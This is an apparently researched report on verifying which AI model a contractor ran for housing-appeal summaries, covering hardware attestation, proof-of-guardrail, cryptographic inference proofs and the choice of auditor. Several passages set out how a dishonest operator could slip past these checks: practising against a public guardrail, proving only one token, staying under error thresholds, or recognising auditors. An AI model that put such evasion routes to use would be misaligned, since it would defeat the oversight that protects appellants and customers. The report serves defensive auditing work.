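Random reruns with Token-DiFR are a useful supplement because they do not depend on the contractor's hardware. If a contractor forged an attestation and ran a cheaper model often enough for a monthly sample to catch it, the county would find out even if it never discovered the hardware attack. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require much more computation.

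### Proving that a safety filter ran

The same hardware can attest a program other than the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use the hardware to show that an answer passed through a particular guardrail, a filter that checks what an agent receives, does or returns. The developer puts a public guardrail in a wrapper program, which the TEE measures. The developer's private agent then loads inside the wrapper, and all its inputs and outputs must pass through the guardrail.

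For each input $x$ and response $r$, the TEE signs the measurement $m$ of the wrapper together with

$$d = H(x, r).$$

The user compares $m$ with the measurement of the published wrapper, recomputes $d$ from the text and checks the signature. The agent's instructions stay secret. Jin and colleagues also allow a version that hashes only the response, but it would work poorly for the county because the contractor could attach a genuine response to the wrong appeal.

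The researchers, some of whom work at Sahara AI, tested the system on agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw. They changed a line of the guardrail 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the check detected every change. Protection increased response time by 34% on average. Signing added about another tenth of a second, and checking took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, versus $0.0104 for a basic one, mainly because the protected program needs more memory.

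Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety. A guardrail can run correctly and still make mistakes. In their test, the filter model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until a harmful answer gets through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent bypass the guardrail from inside.

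Their experiment was also limited because Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the program that sent the request but not the model that replied. Jin and colleagues disclose this and leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services. If the county used this setup, its filter would itself be an open-weight model run by an unknown operator.

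### Whom the relying party ends up trusting

Attestation replaces trust in the contractor with trust in at least three other parties. The chip makers have to keep their signing keys secret and build hardware that works as they claim. Outsiders can only partly check whether the hardware works as claimed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2026) describe components of NVIDIA's protected mode as proprietary and some of its functions as undocumented.

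The county also has to trust whoever wrote the measured software. A matching measurement shows that the machine runs a particular build, but that build may contain a fault or a hidden instruction. County officers cannot check for these themselves, so they need an independent programmer to read the code and compile it. Every update changes the measurement and requires another review, at least of the changed parts. If the contractor wrote the software and nobody else has read it, the attestation shows only that the contractor is running its own program.

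The third party is whoever guards the building. Sometimes one company fills more than one of these roles. Jin and colleagues ran their experiment on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and trusted Amazon to both measure the code and protect the keys. The Ritual employee argues that Nitro is not a hardware TEE, because it does not encrypt memory, but praises it for making the dependence on Amazon clear. Relying on Amazon may be acceptable if the contractor is under suspicion but Amazon is not.

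The appellant chose none of these parties and was not connected to the machine when it processed the appeal. An encrypted connection gives evidence only to the person at the other end, so the attested program should sign the hash of each input and answer, as proof-of-guardrail does. The county should keep the signature, the attestation and the full text in the appeal file, so that an expert for the appellant could check them years later without the contractor's help. If the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate in the meantime, the tribunal will also need evidence that the contractor had not broken into the machine before the program signed the answer.

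## Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer

An operator can produce a cryptographic proof of inference without a special chip, by doing extra calculations on top of running the model. These produce a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, even years later. Attestation and rerunning the model both take far less computation, but attestation requires trust in the signing chip and its maker, and rerunning requires a machine that can run the model.

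Such a proof has to be sound and complete. *JSTprove* (2025) defines soundness as leaving a cheating operator only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. Completeness means that an honest operator can always produce a proof. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the operator of a closed model could use one to prove which weights it ran while keeping them secret.

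### From weights to a proof

The operator begins by committing to the weights. Proof systems use a commitment that supports short proofs about parts of the data, because with a plain hash of the file, a checker would need all 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B to confirm anything about a single weight. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) first expands the weights into a longer list of numbers with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes at least half of the encoded numbers. A checker who looks at a modest number of random positions will then almost certainly notice a false weight. The operator hashes the encoded numbers in pieces, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, which is the commitment.

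Next, someone has to rewrite the model to use whole numbers, rounding its weights and activations. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, but ordinary inference rounds at each step, so its results depend on the order of the additions. For operations other than addition and multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, the integer version looks up the result in a fixed table, and the proof shows that every looked-up value is in the table.

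The arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a large prime number, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 12 and 5 are the same, so an operator could pass off 5 as the product of 3 and 4. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the proof also limits the size of every intermediate result so that none can wrap.

The operator then runs the integer model and proves that each step followed from the one before. The county needs only the commitment, the input, the answer and the proof to check the result.

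### Sumcheck on a small matrix product

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The sumcheck protocol lets a checker confirm such a product without redoing it. Suppose that one step multiplies a table of activations $A$ by a table of weights $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

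Each entry of the result combines a row of $A$ with a column of $B$, so 19 is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. To test the result the contractor claims, the county picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3.

The contractor uses the first number to mix the rows of $A$, multiplying the first row by 1 − 2 = −1 and the second by 2, then adding them to get 5 and 6. It uses the second number to mix the columns of $B$ in the same way, with multipliers of −2 and 3, and gets 8 and 10. If the claimed result is correct, mixing its rows and columns with the same multipliers has to give 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. The county mixes the claimed result and gets 2 × 19 − 3 × 22 − 4 × 43 + 6 × 50 = 100.

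The county still has not seen the 5, 6, 8 and 10, and in a real model there would be thousands of them. The protocol replaces them with one number from each table. The 5 and 6 are the values of the line $5+x$ at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and the 8 and 10 are the values of $8+2x$. The contractor multiplies the two lines and sends the product:

$$g(x)=(5+x)(8+2x)=40+18x+2x^2.$$

The county checks that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$. It then picks another random number, say 4, and computes $g(4)=144$. The contractor has to show that the two lines reach 9 and 16 at $x=4$, since 9 × 16 = 144. It proves the 16 with the commitment to the weights. The 9 comes from activations that an earlier step of the model produced, so the county next checks the 9 against that step. The county works backwards like this until it reaches the input, which it already has.

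Suppose the contractor changes the 50 to 51. The mixed result becomes 106, and the contractor has to send a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as $43+18x+2x^2$. At $x=4$ this gives 147 instead of 144. A false formula of this kind agrees with the true one for at most two values of $x$, so if the county picks $x$ from two billion values, the contractor escapes detection about once in a billion attempts. Solberg's system picks from a range so large that the chance is negligible.

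For a two-by-two table, the check takes more work than the multiplication. It saves more work as tables get larger, because each round halves the number of terms left in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds.

The contractor computes each random number as a hash of everything in the proof up to that point, so the county does not have to be present to pick it. This stops the contractor from choosing a convenient value, and anyone can recompute the hash later. The contractor could still make many attempts in private and keep one that passes, so the chance of success per attempt has to be tiny. Solberg puts it at $2^{-103}$.

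### FlashProve and its price

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced the proof system FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from institutions including MIT and the Swiss university EPFL. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the operator.

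The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. The amount of work FlashProve does depends on that smaller number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that a single H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one thread.

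The higher speed requires a queue of requests to prove together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve reached it by proving 24 requests at once, and that a single request ran at 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. Even the single-request speed is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

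Proving still took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to process the same text as a prompt. The higher figure compares proving with vLLM under its heaviest load, when it uses its hardware most efficiently. Generating an answer takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would be lower for long answers. An operator that proved every response would still need many times its present hardware.

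The county could not use FlashProve for its appeals, because an appeal and its summary come to about 5,300 tokens in the earlier example and FlashProve accepts at most 1,024. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models and does not support random sampling.

FlashProve's default setting has a more serious weakness. Solberg explains that the proof covers only one token, the integer model's first choice after the text it has been given. A contractor could therefore write a hostile summary by hand, have the model add the final full stop, and produce a valid proof of that full stop alone. FlashProve can instead check every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to its speed.

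Checking every token is also a problem because the integer model and the ordinary one often choose different tokens. The FlashProve team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's first choices, without running the full proof. None of the replies matched at every position. In the team's figures for ordinary text, cited by Solberg, the first choices of the integer and 16-bit versions differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match completely.

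The 192 mismatches mean that an operator has to serve the integer model and cannot keep its usual software and add proofs afterwards. They are not evidence that the operator substituted another model. FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the first choice, but the looser the rule, the more room a contractor has to pick a harsher word.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, to verify that the protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote two programs to check FlashProve's proofs, a slow one in Lean and a fast one for daily use, and the two programs agreed on every test. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Anthropic measured the speed figures itself, and it labels the code an unmaintained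 research artifact.

### What published weights make easier

FlashProve has to hide the weights, which complicates the commitment. Each commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and serves about 16 million requests before the operator has to prepare another. As with attestation, a customer of a closed model also has to trust the company's claim that the committed weights are the ones it advertises.

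Solberg designed Sable for open-weight models, where anyone can check whether a commitment matches the published weights. A fixed program converts the weights to integers, so the county can run it on Qwen's files and compute the commitment itself. If the contractor had retrained its copy on harsh decisions, its commitment would differ from the county's. The same commitment can be used for any number of proofs. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a closed model's weights, but this is harmless when the weights are already public. The proofs also reveal some intermediate results that depend on the appeal, so the county should protect the proofs as carefully as the appeal itself.

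A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including every token, the stopping rule and any random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a number the customer supplies, so the contractor cannot pick a seed that suits it. Solberg tested three Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, one workstation GPU proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

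A fortyfold increase in computing is probably impractical for a company that answers millions of requests, but it is less of a problem for the county. If the cost rises in proportion to length, proving 1,000 appeals of 5,300 tokens each would cost about $85 a month. Storage would be a bigger problem, since the proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 mebibytes (about 141 megabytes) and a month's proofs would exceed 140 gigabytes. The county would also need someone to adapt the software, because Solberg did not test Qwen3.8-27B.

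The integer model also differs slightly from the original. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. Exam results were affected much less, and the integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But as with any quantized copy, the county would have to test the integer version itself before relying on it. An auditor who compares answers with those from the original weights might also flag an honest contractor, because the two versions often differ.

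Once the contractor serves an integer model, the county may not need proofs. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order and on any chip, so an auditor with the weights, the input and the seed can rerun the model and require an exact match. This costs about a fortieth as much as a proof and avoids the allowance for rounding that complicates other reruns. A proof is worth the extra cost when the person checking cannot run the model and does not trust anyone who can. An appellant's expert could check a Sable proof on a single processor core in under a minute.

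#### A cheaper check for customers who take part

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies even more on public weights. It is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name. The operator runs the model and sends the customer the results of its matrix multiplications. The customer's computer does the remaining steps, which take much less computation, and tests each multiplication with a random mix of its entries, as in the first step of the sumcheck example. Working out the mixes requires some preparation for each matrix, which anyone can do or check because the weights are public.

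The operator does almost no extra work. In the researchers' tests, a laptop without a separate graphics chip received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from the 400-billion-weight Llama 4. The model also stays closer to the original than Solberg's does, because the customer's computer returns to floating point between multiplications. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed from the original's by at most 0.2%, compared with 8.3% for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B.

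Maverick would suit the county better than it would suit the appellant. The county's computer would check each answer as it arrived, over a fast connection, using random numbers that the contractor could not predict. An appellant who wanted to repeat the check months later would need all the intermediate results, because Maverick produces no compact proof to put in the appeal file.

### Proofs that cover finished replies, and proofs that tolerate errors

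*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every token of a reply. It takes the finished text and proves that each token is the right one given those before it, which keeps the proof much smaller than following the model as it writes one token after another. The system proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and checking took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

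DeepProve is slower than the newer systems and its test models are less demanding, but outside referees reviewed the paper before CCS, a computer security conference, accepted it. Referees do not usually repeat speed measurements, though, and six of the ten researchers are affiliated with Lagrange Labs, a company that develops proof technology.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, objects to proving an integer model because hardly any operator serves one. Song wants to prove what ordinary servers do, including floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. The operator runs its usual software with a small addition that records intermediate results. A second program then picks pieces of the computation at random and proves that each was correct within an allowance for rounding. The operator's commitment covers the weights, the precision, the sampling rule and any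 hidden instructions, so it would bind the contractor on all four.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee. Two public thresholds, both one half by default, limit how much of the computation may fall outside the rounding allowance and how many tokens may break the sampling rule. Song states that an operator could skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass.

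The thresholds are high because Song aims to catch operators trying to save money. If a contractor sends an appeal to a cheaper model, every piece of that computation is wrong, so the proof fails even if the contractor does this to only one appeal in a thousand. Mixing two models within one answer would stay under the threshold, but it would save less than half the cost and require keeping both models loaded.

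The appellant gets much less protection. The numerical score is only one or two tokens long, so a contractor that changed it from 62 to 41 in a 300-token answer would alter less than 1% of the tokens. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the cost by about 6.6, but would still leave room for 29 altered tokens. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output or against an operator that retries the sampling until it gets an answer it likes. Rerunning the appellant's own case with a seed chosen by the county would provide better evidence on both points.

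The largest full test Song reports proved one response from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights. This took 450 seconds on a GPU, with a setting that allows about a one-in-a-million chance of a false proof. The system caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tried. In separate tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic. Song checked much of the mathematics in Lean and published the code, but has not yet proved that the faster version doesn't leak confidential information. For an open-weight model, that matters mainly if the operator's instructions are confidential.

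| System | What a proof covers | Models tested | Cost of proving | Scrutiny so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One token by default, after at most 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | 70 to 95 times prompt processing | Protocol checked in Lean, public code, speeds measured by Anthropic |
| Sable | The whole reply, including sampling | Three Qwen models (30 to 32 billion) | 41 to 50 times running the integer model | Public code, speeds measured by Solberg |
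| DeepProve | Every token of the reply | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | One minute for 174 or 86 tokens | Accepted at a security conference |
| FlashProve-Next | The reply, with errors below a public threshold | Qwen3-0.6B in full, larger models in part | 450 seconds for one response | Much of the mathematics checked in Lean, public code, speeds measured by Song |

Of the four, Sable comes closest to what the county needs, since it handles whole appeals and was built for public weights. But it is new, and one person wrote the paper. Before a tribunal relied on such a proof, an independent cryptographer would have to examine the checking program in particular, because a mistake there could make it accept false proofs. A mistake in the program that produces the proofs is less dangerous, since a sound checker would reject a false proof however the contractor made it.

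### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof that covers the whole reply establishes that a particular set of weights produced that reply from a particular input and settings. If the model misread a date and its summary wrongly described an appeal as late, the proof would still be valid.

A proof also can't show that the model is suitable for the work. Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, which would help a county that had tested its contractor's model thoroughly. But if nobody had tested the model on housing appeals, the appellant couldn't learn how well it handles them from a proof that the contractor used it.

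A proof also does not cover anything the contractor did before or after running the model. It does not show whether the contractor kept a copy of the appeal, or whether a separate filter removed a sentence before the officer saw the summary. The county can detect a missing sentence by comparing the officer's text with the proven answer, but no proof of inference can rule out a secret copy.

The greatest danger to the appellant may be an incomplete input. Suppose the contractor's application drops a doctor's letter while extracting text from the uploaded file. The contractor can still prove, correctly, that Qwen3.8-27B wrote the summary from the remaining text. The appellant's lawyer could discover the omission by comparing the proven input with the original file, which requires access to both but no cryptography. The county could prevent this fault by extracting the text itself, keeping a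 copy, and accepting only proofs whose input contains that text in full.

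## Who could run the auditor

In the housing case, someone has to compare the contractor's record with the original appeal file, and neither side is well placed to do it. The county can get both documents but may prefer not to find a fault, and the appellant has a strong reason to check but cannot see the contractor's record.

A good auditor would meet four conditions. It would be independent of the operator, so that it loses nothing by reporting a fault. It would have access to real requests, answers and records, because an operator can treat test questions differently. It would have a reference copy of the model, the hardware to run it and people who can interpret the results. And it would owe a duty to the relying party, so that it has to report a fault that harms appellants even when the paying customer would rather not know.

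*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses an older classification of audits from fields such as finance and environmental protection. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking. Raji and colleagues warn that people use "third-party" loosely, sometimes for a consultant whom the audited company pays, so the label is weak evidence of independence.

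### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor may examine. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations and retrain it. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing log probabilities. Outside-the-box access means information about how a company built and runs the system, including its code, documentation and internal test results.

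Because the weights are public, anyone can have white-box access to the published Qwen3.8-27B, but most outsiders have only black-box access to whatever the contractor is running, and some don't have even that. These outsiders also lack outside-the-box information about the contractor's service.

An auditor limited to queries can conclude that the service's answers to certain prompts differ from the reference copy's, or that a test of a given strength found no difference. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the operator can recognise the auditor. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaws. With queries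 alone, the auditor also cannot study a filter separately from the model, so it cannot tell which of the two left something out.

An auditor with the logs can rerun particular past answers with the recorded seed, read the hidden instructions and work out which appeals a fault affected. But the contractor writes the logs. A hash that the county received at the time reveals later changes, but it does not show that the log was complete or true when the hash was made. The auditor should at least count the entries. If the county sent 1,000 appeals and the log holds 1,040 runs, the contractor may have scored some appeals more than once and kept the result it liked.

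On the contractor's premises, an auditor can hash the weights file loaded on the machine and check whether the hardware could run the promised model. A single 48-gigabyte GPU, for example, is too small to hold Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits. A visit covers only one day and one building, so the auditor has to arrive unannounced and compare the machines with the contractor's invoices, in case most appeals are processed elsewhere. If the contractor has openly retrained the model and wants to keep its version secret, the auditor could use what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets it run any test on the system without being able to copy the weights.

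Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit report must state what access the auditor had. Three of them work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. But Raji and colleagues reached a similar view from a survey of audits in other industries. Every scheme they examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, while outsiders who examine AI products struggle to get such information.

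### The operator, the router and the customers

The operator has the best access of any candidate. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, reports in *The Benchmark Gap* that it compares its output with reference implementations, using log probabilities among other measures, and reruns its tests periodically to catch new faults. An outsider might need weeks to find an error that these tests find overnight. But the people who would discover deliberate cheating work for the company that decided to cheat. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Self-testing therefore helps an operator find faults, but it is poor evidence that the operator is honest. The county should still require the contractor to keep its test results, since they can show when it learned of a fault.

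A router handles real requests from many customers, so it can compare several operators on the same kind of work and stop using any that fail. In the forum discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the owner of a router called Glama wrote that it had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment gives no evidence, and removing every host suggests that Glama could not tell which ones were honest. A router that earns a fee on each request also loses income when it drops a cheap, popular host. And because a router can alter answers itself, someone else has to audit it.

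The customer can require by contract what most outsiders can only request. The county can refuse to sign unless the contractor accepts the county's seeds, hands over full records and allows visits. It also has the real appeals and answers. It usually has no one who can run a reference copy, but it could hire someone.

The county's interests are a bigger difficulty. Raji and colleagues observe that companies making software for the police naturally put the needs of the police first, even though the people being policed may want something different. A county running an audit could likewise concentrate on price, speed and uptime and never check whether the model marks down tenants with rent arrears.

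A group of customers can share the cost of hardware and staff, and can also detect rarer cheating. Suppose 20 counties use the same contractor, which alters 0.5% of its answers, and each check catches 90% of alterations. A county that makes 66 checks a month has a 26% chance of catching the contractor. If all 20 make that many checks and pool their results, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if the contractor cheats only one county, the other 19 find nothing and that county's chance remains 26%. Pooling also does little about shared interests, because every member would have to pay for reopening its decisions.

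### When the developer tests other hosts

A model's developer is in some ways an obvious auditor. It knows how the model should behave, owns the hardware to run it and suffers when a badly run copy makes the model look weak. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. Its K2 Vendor Verifier compares other hosts' services with its own. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports that users had complained of odd test scores. It traced many of these to wrong sampling settings, then found widespread differences between hosts.

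#### What the verifier measures

The original verifier sends a host 4,000 requests that offer the model various tools. It measures two things, of which the first is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Precision $P$ is the share of the host's tool calls that fall on requests where Moonshot's service also made one. Recall $R$ is the share of the official service's calls that the host matches. The verifier combines them into a score called F1:

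$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a test with an F1 score of 83.57%, based on a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%. Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when the company tested it repeatedly, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore set the pass mark for this model, Kimi-K2-0905, at 80%.

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that follow the format specified in the request. The table shows some of the November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. vLLM is an open-source program, and the other rows are companies.

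| Host or software | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovitaAI | 80% or more | 1,299 | 100% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 1,271 | 96.70% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Nebius's version called tools about half as often as most of the others. Groq's version formatted every call correctly but matched Moonshot's service less often on when to make one. These differences are large for anyone building an agent, but they do not show what caused them. Moonshot reached several hosts, including Chutes and Together, through OpenRouter, so a fault in the router could have lowered those hosts' scores.

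#### Why an honest host can score badly

The engineer who wrote vLLM's account ran Kimi-K2-0905 from the published files and at first got only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The engineer traced the failures to three faults. vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, because Moonshot's template had not declared it properly. The template also garbled some empty messages, and vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels deviated slightly from the expected form. After Moonshot corrected its template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. A host that had used the original files in good faith would have looked like one of the worst cheats on the list, partly because of Moonshot's mistake.

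About a quarter of the tool calls still broke the rules, often by requesting a tool that the customer had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model may choose and is not part of the published weights. Five entries in the November results, including Together's, have a schema accuracy of 72% or 73%, close to the 76% for plain vLLM. The hosts behind them may simply have been running the published model without such a component. A host with perfect formatting may have added one, which would also improve a quantized model's formatting.

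The verifier therefore tests how closely a host resembles Moonshot's service, not whether it runs the published weights. The margin allowed for randomness also lets a host cheat. Suppose the genuine model scores 84% and a cheaper substitute scores 70%. If both call tools about equally often, a host could send the substitute more than a quarter of its requests and still score 80%.

Moonshot's reference service can also be wrong. A developer of the programming tool Kilocode complains in a post on Moonshot's forum, *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, that the service rejects some tool definitions that the relevant standard allows. A host that accepted them would differ from the reference because it followed the standard more closely.

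#### How hosts responded, and what Moonshot gains

Moonshot later widened the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released alongside Kimi K2.6. The verifier has six checks, including tests of image reading, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose quantization that shorter tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and promises to publish a table of results.

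Fireworks says its version of Kimi K2.5 matched the official service on the verifier. The model sometimes stopped mid-reasoning without calling a tool, so Fireworks contacted Moonshot and added a restriction similar to the official one. Fireworks attributes some remaining instability to the model. NVIDIA also used the verifier for the scores on its Kimi K2.5 page. Chutes and AtlasCloud scored about 49% in an earlier round, according to SourcePulse's automated summary, *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*. Both passed in November, but Moonshot had changed the measure in between, so how much they improved is unclear.

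Fireworks did not accept Moonshot's first check, which requires a host to enforce the recommended sampling settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* documents a version in which a program sends wrong values and records whether the host rejects them. Fireworks uses the recommended values as defaults but lets customers change them, which it says developers expect. A host that openly gives customers this choice is not deceiving them. When the model reasons before answering, Moonshot's rule also fixes the temperature at 1, so auditors cannot use the temperature-zero test that Karvonen and colleagues used on five companies.

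Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the results as help in choosing a provider, then promotes the official service as "a major performance boost" for tool calls. Moonshot grades hosts on how closely they agree with that service, so no rival can outscore it. Moonshot also has a reason to grade some hosts leniently. In a March 2026 statement that Willison reproduces, it described an "authorized commercial partnership" under which the programming company Cursor used a Kimi model through Fireworks.

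None of this shows that Moonshot manipulated a score. Several rivals did very well, and Moonshot released code and test data that others can use. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an outside adaptation, replays the official prompts and compares a host's behaviour with a stored record of Moonshot's. But a host can also study public prompts and prepare for them.

A county using Qwen3.8-27B could benefit from a similar tool, mainly for finding unintentional faults before the contractor's service goes live. As the auditor, Alibaba would have the same conflict of interest as Moonshot, because it also sells cloud computing. It would also have no access to real appeals and no duty to the people who filed them.

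### Paid auditors, public bodies and outsiders

A private auditor can specialise, buying the hardware once and using it for many clients. It can also sign a confidentiality agreement that lets it read appeals and inspect machines. But it depends on whoever pays it. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue by the consulting company ORCAA as a case where the audited company influenced how the public learned of the findings. The same could happen whether the money comes from the county, the contractor or a deposit, so the rules on selection and payment matter as much as the auditor's skill.

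A company can also overstate what a narrow test showed. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. At the time, it was facing legal action over how it had collected its photographs. A contractor could advertise an independent audit that checked for quantization but did not examine the contractor's hidden instructions to the model.

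A public body such as a state auditor has no competing product to sell. The law can give it the power to enter buildings and demand records, and a duty to people who never chose the operator. In principle it could pass all four tests, but public bodies' record with AI is less encouraging. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. It began measuring these differences after researchers outside government exposed the problem.

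Public bodies also lack staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US bill, called for 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission for this reason. Raji and colleagues found that bodies with limited capacity tend to inspect after a complaint or when an indicator points to a risk. Complaints work for restaurants because customers know when they fall ill, but an appellant who does not know that a model processed their file would not know to complain about it.

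Journalists, academics and volunteers are often the most independent auditors. Raji and colleagues report that these outsiders' findings about tenant screening, child welfare and criminal justice software led to lawsuits and to companies withdrawing or redesigning products. Open weights help outsiders more than they help any other candidate, because outsiders can run their own reference copy of the model without permission. Gao and colleagues used this method to audit the companies hosting Llama.

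Outsiders depend on queries, however, and the county's contractor may have no public endpoint to query. They could ask appellants to share their files, but they would still need the contractor's records to check the answers. They also have no obligation to repeat an audit, so a newspaper may test the contractor once, publish an excellent story and not test it again.

| Candidate | Independence from the operator | Access | Technical means | Duty to the relying party |
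|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | None | Everything | Strong | Only what law or contract imposes |
| Developer | Often a rival or partner | Mostly queries | Strong | None to non-customers |
| Router | May earn from the operator's sales | Requests it carries | Can rent them | Mainly to its customers |
| Customer | Legally separate, but may share an interest in silence | Whatever the contract grants | Usually weak | Can conflict with its own interests |
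| Group of customers | Same as one customer | Pooled records | Shared | Same as one customer |
| Paid auditor | Depends on who pays | Whatever the contract grants | Strong | Usually to the client |
| Public body | Usually good | Can be compulsory | Often short of staff | The law can create one |
| Volunteers and journalists | Usually good | Queries and donated files | Cheap with public weights | None enforceable |

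### AI models as auditors

An AI model could do some of this work. It could read 1,000 appeal files and flag every summary that leaves out a document, or search a year of deployment logs for unexplained changes. It would cost much less than a team of lawyers and engineers, and fewer people would see the appellants' medical details.

Whoever runs the auditing model can cheat too, by swapping it for a cheaper one, adding hidden instructions or editing its report. If the county buys the audit from the company that hosts the contractor's model, one dishonest company could write both the summaries and the verdict on them. Adding a third model to check the second wouldn't solve this, because whoever runs the third could cheat in the same ways.

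This regress ends if another party can reproduce the auditor's verdicts on its own machine. The auditor would have to be an open-weight model, and whoever runs it would have to keep the same records the county needs from its contractor. A university or an expert for the appellant could then run the same model on the same files. They could use Token-DiFR to allow for rounding differences, or an integer version of the model to get an exact match. With a closed model, outsiders can only ask the same company again, unless the company supplies proof or attestation of what it ran.

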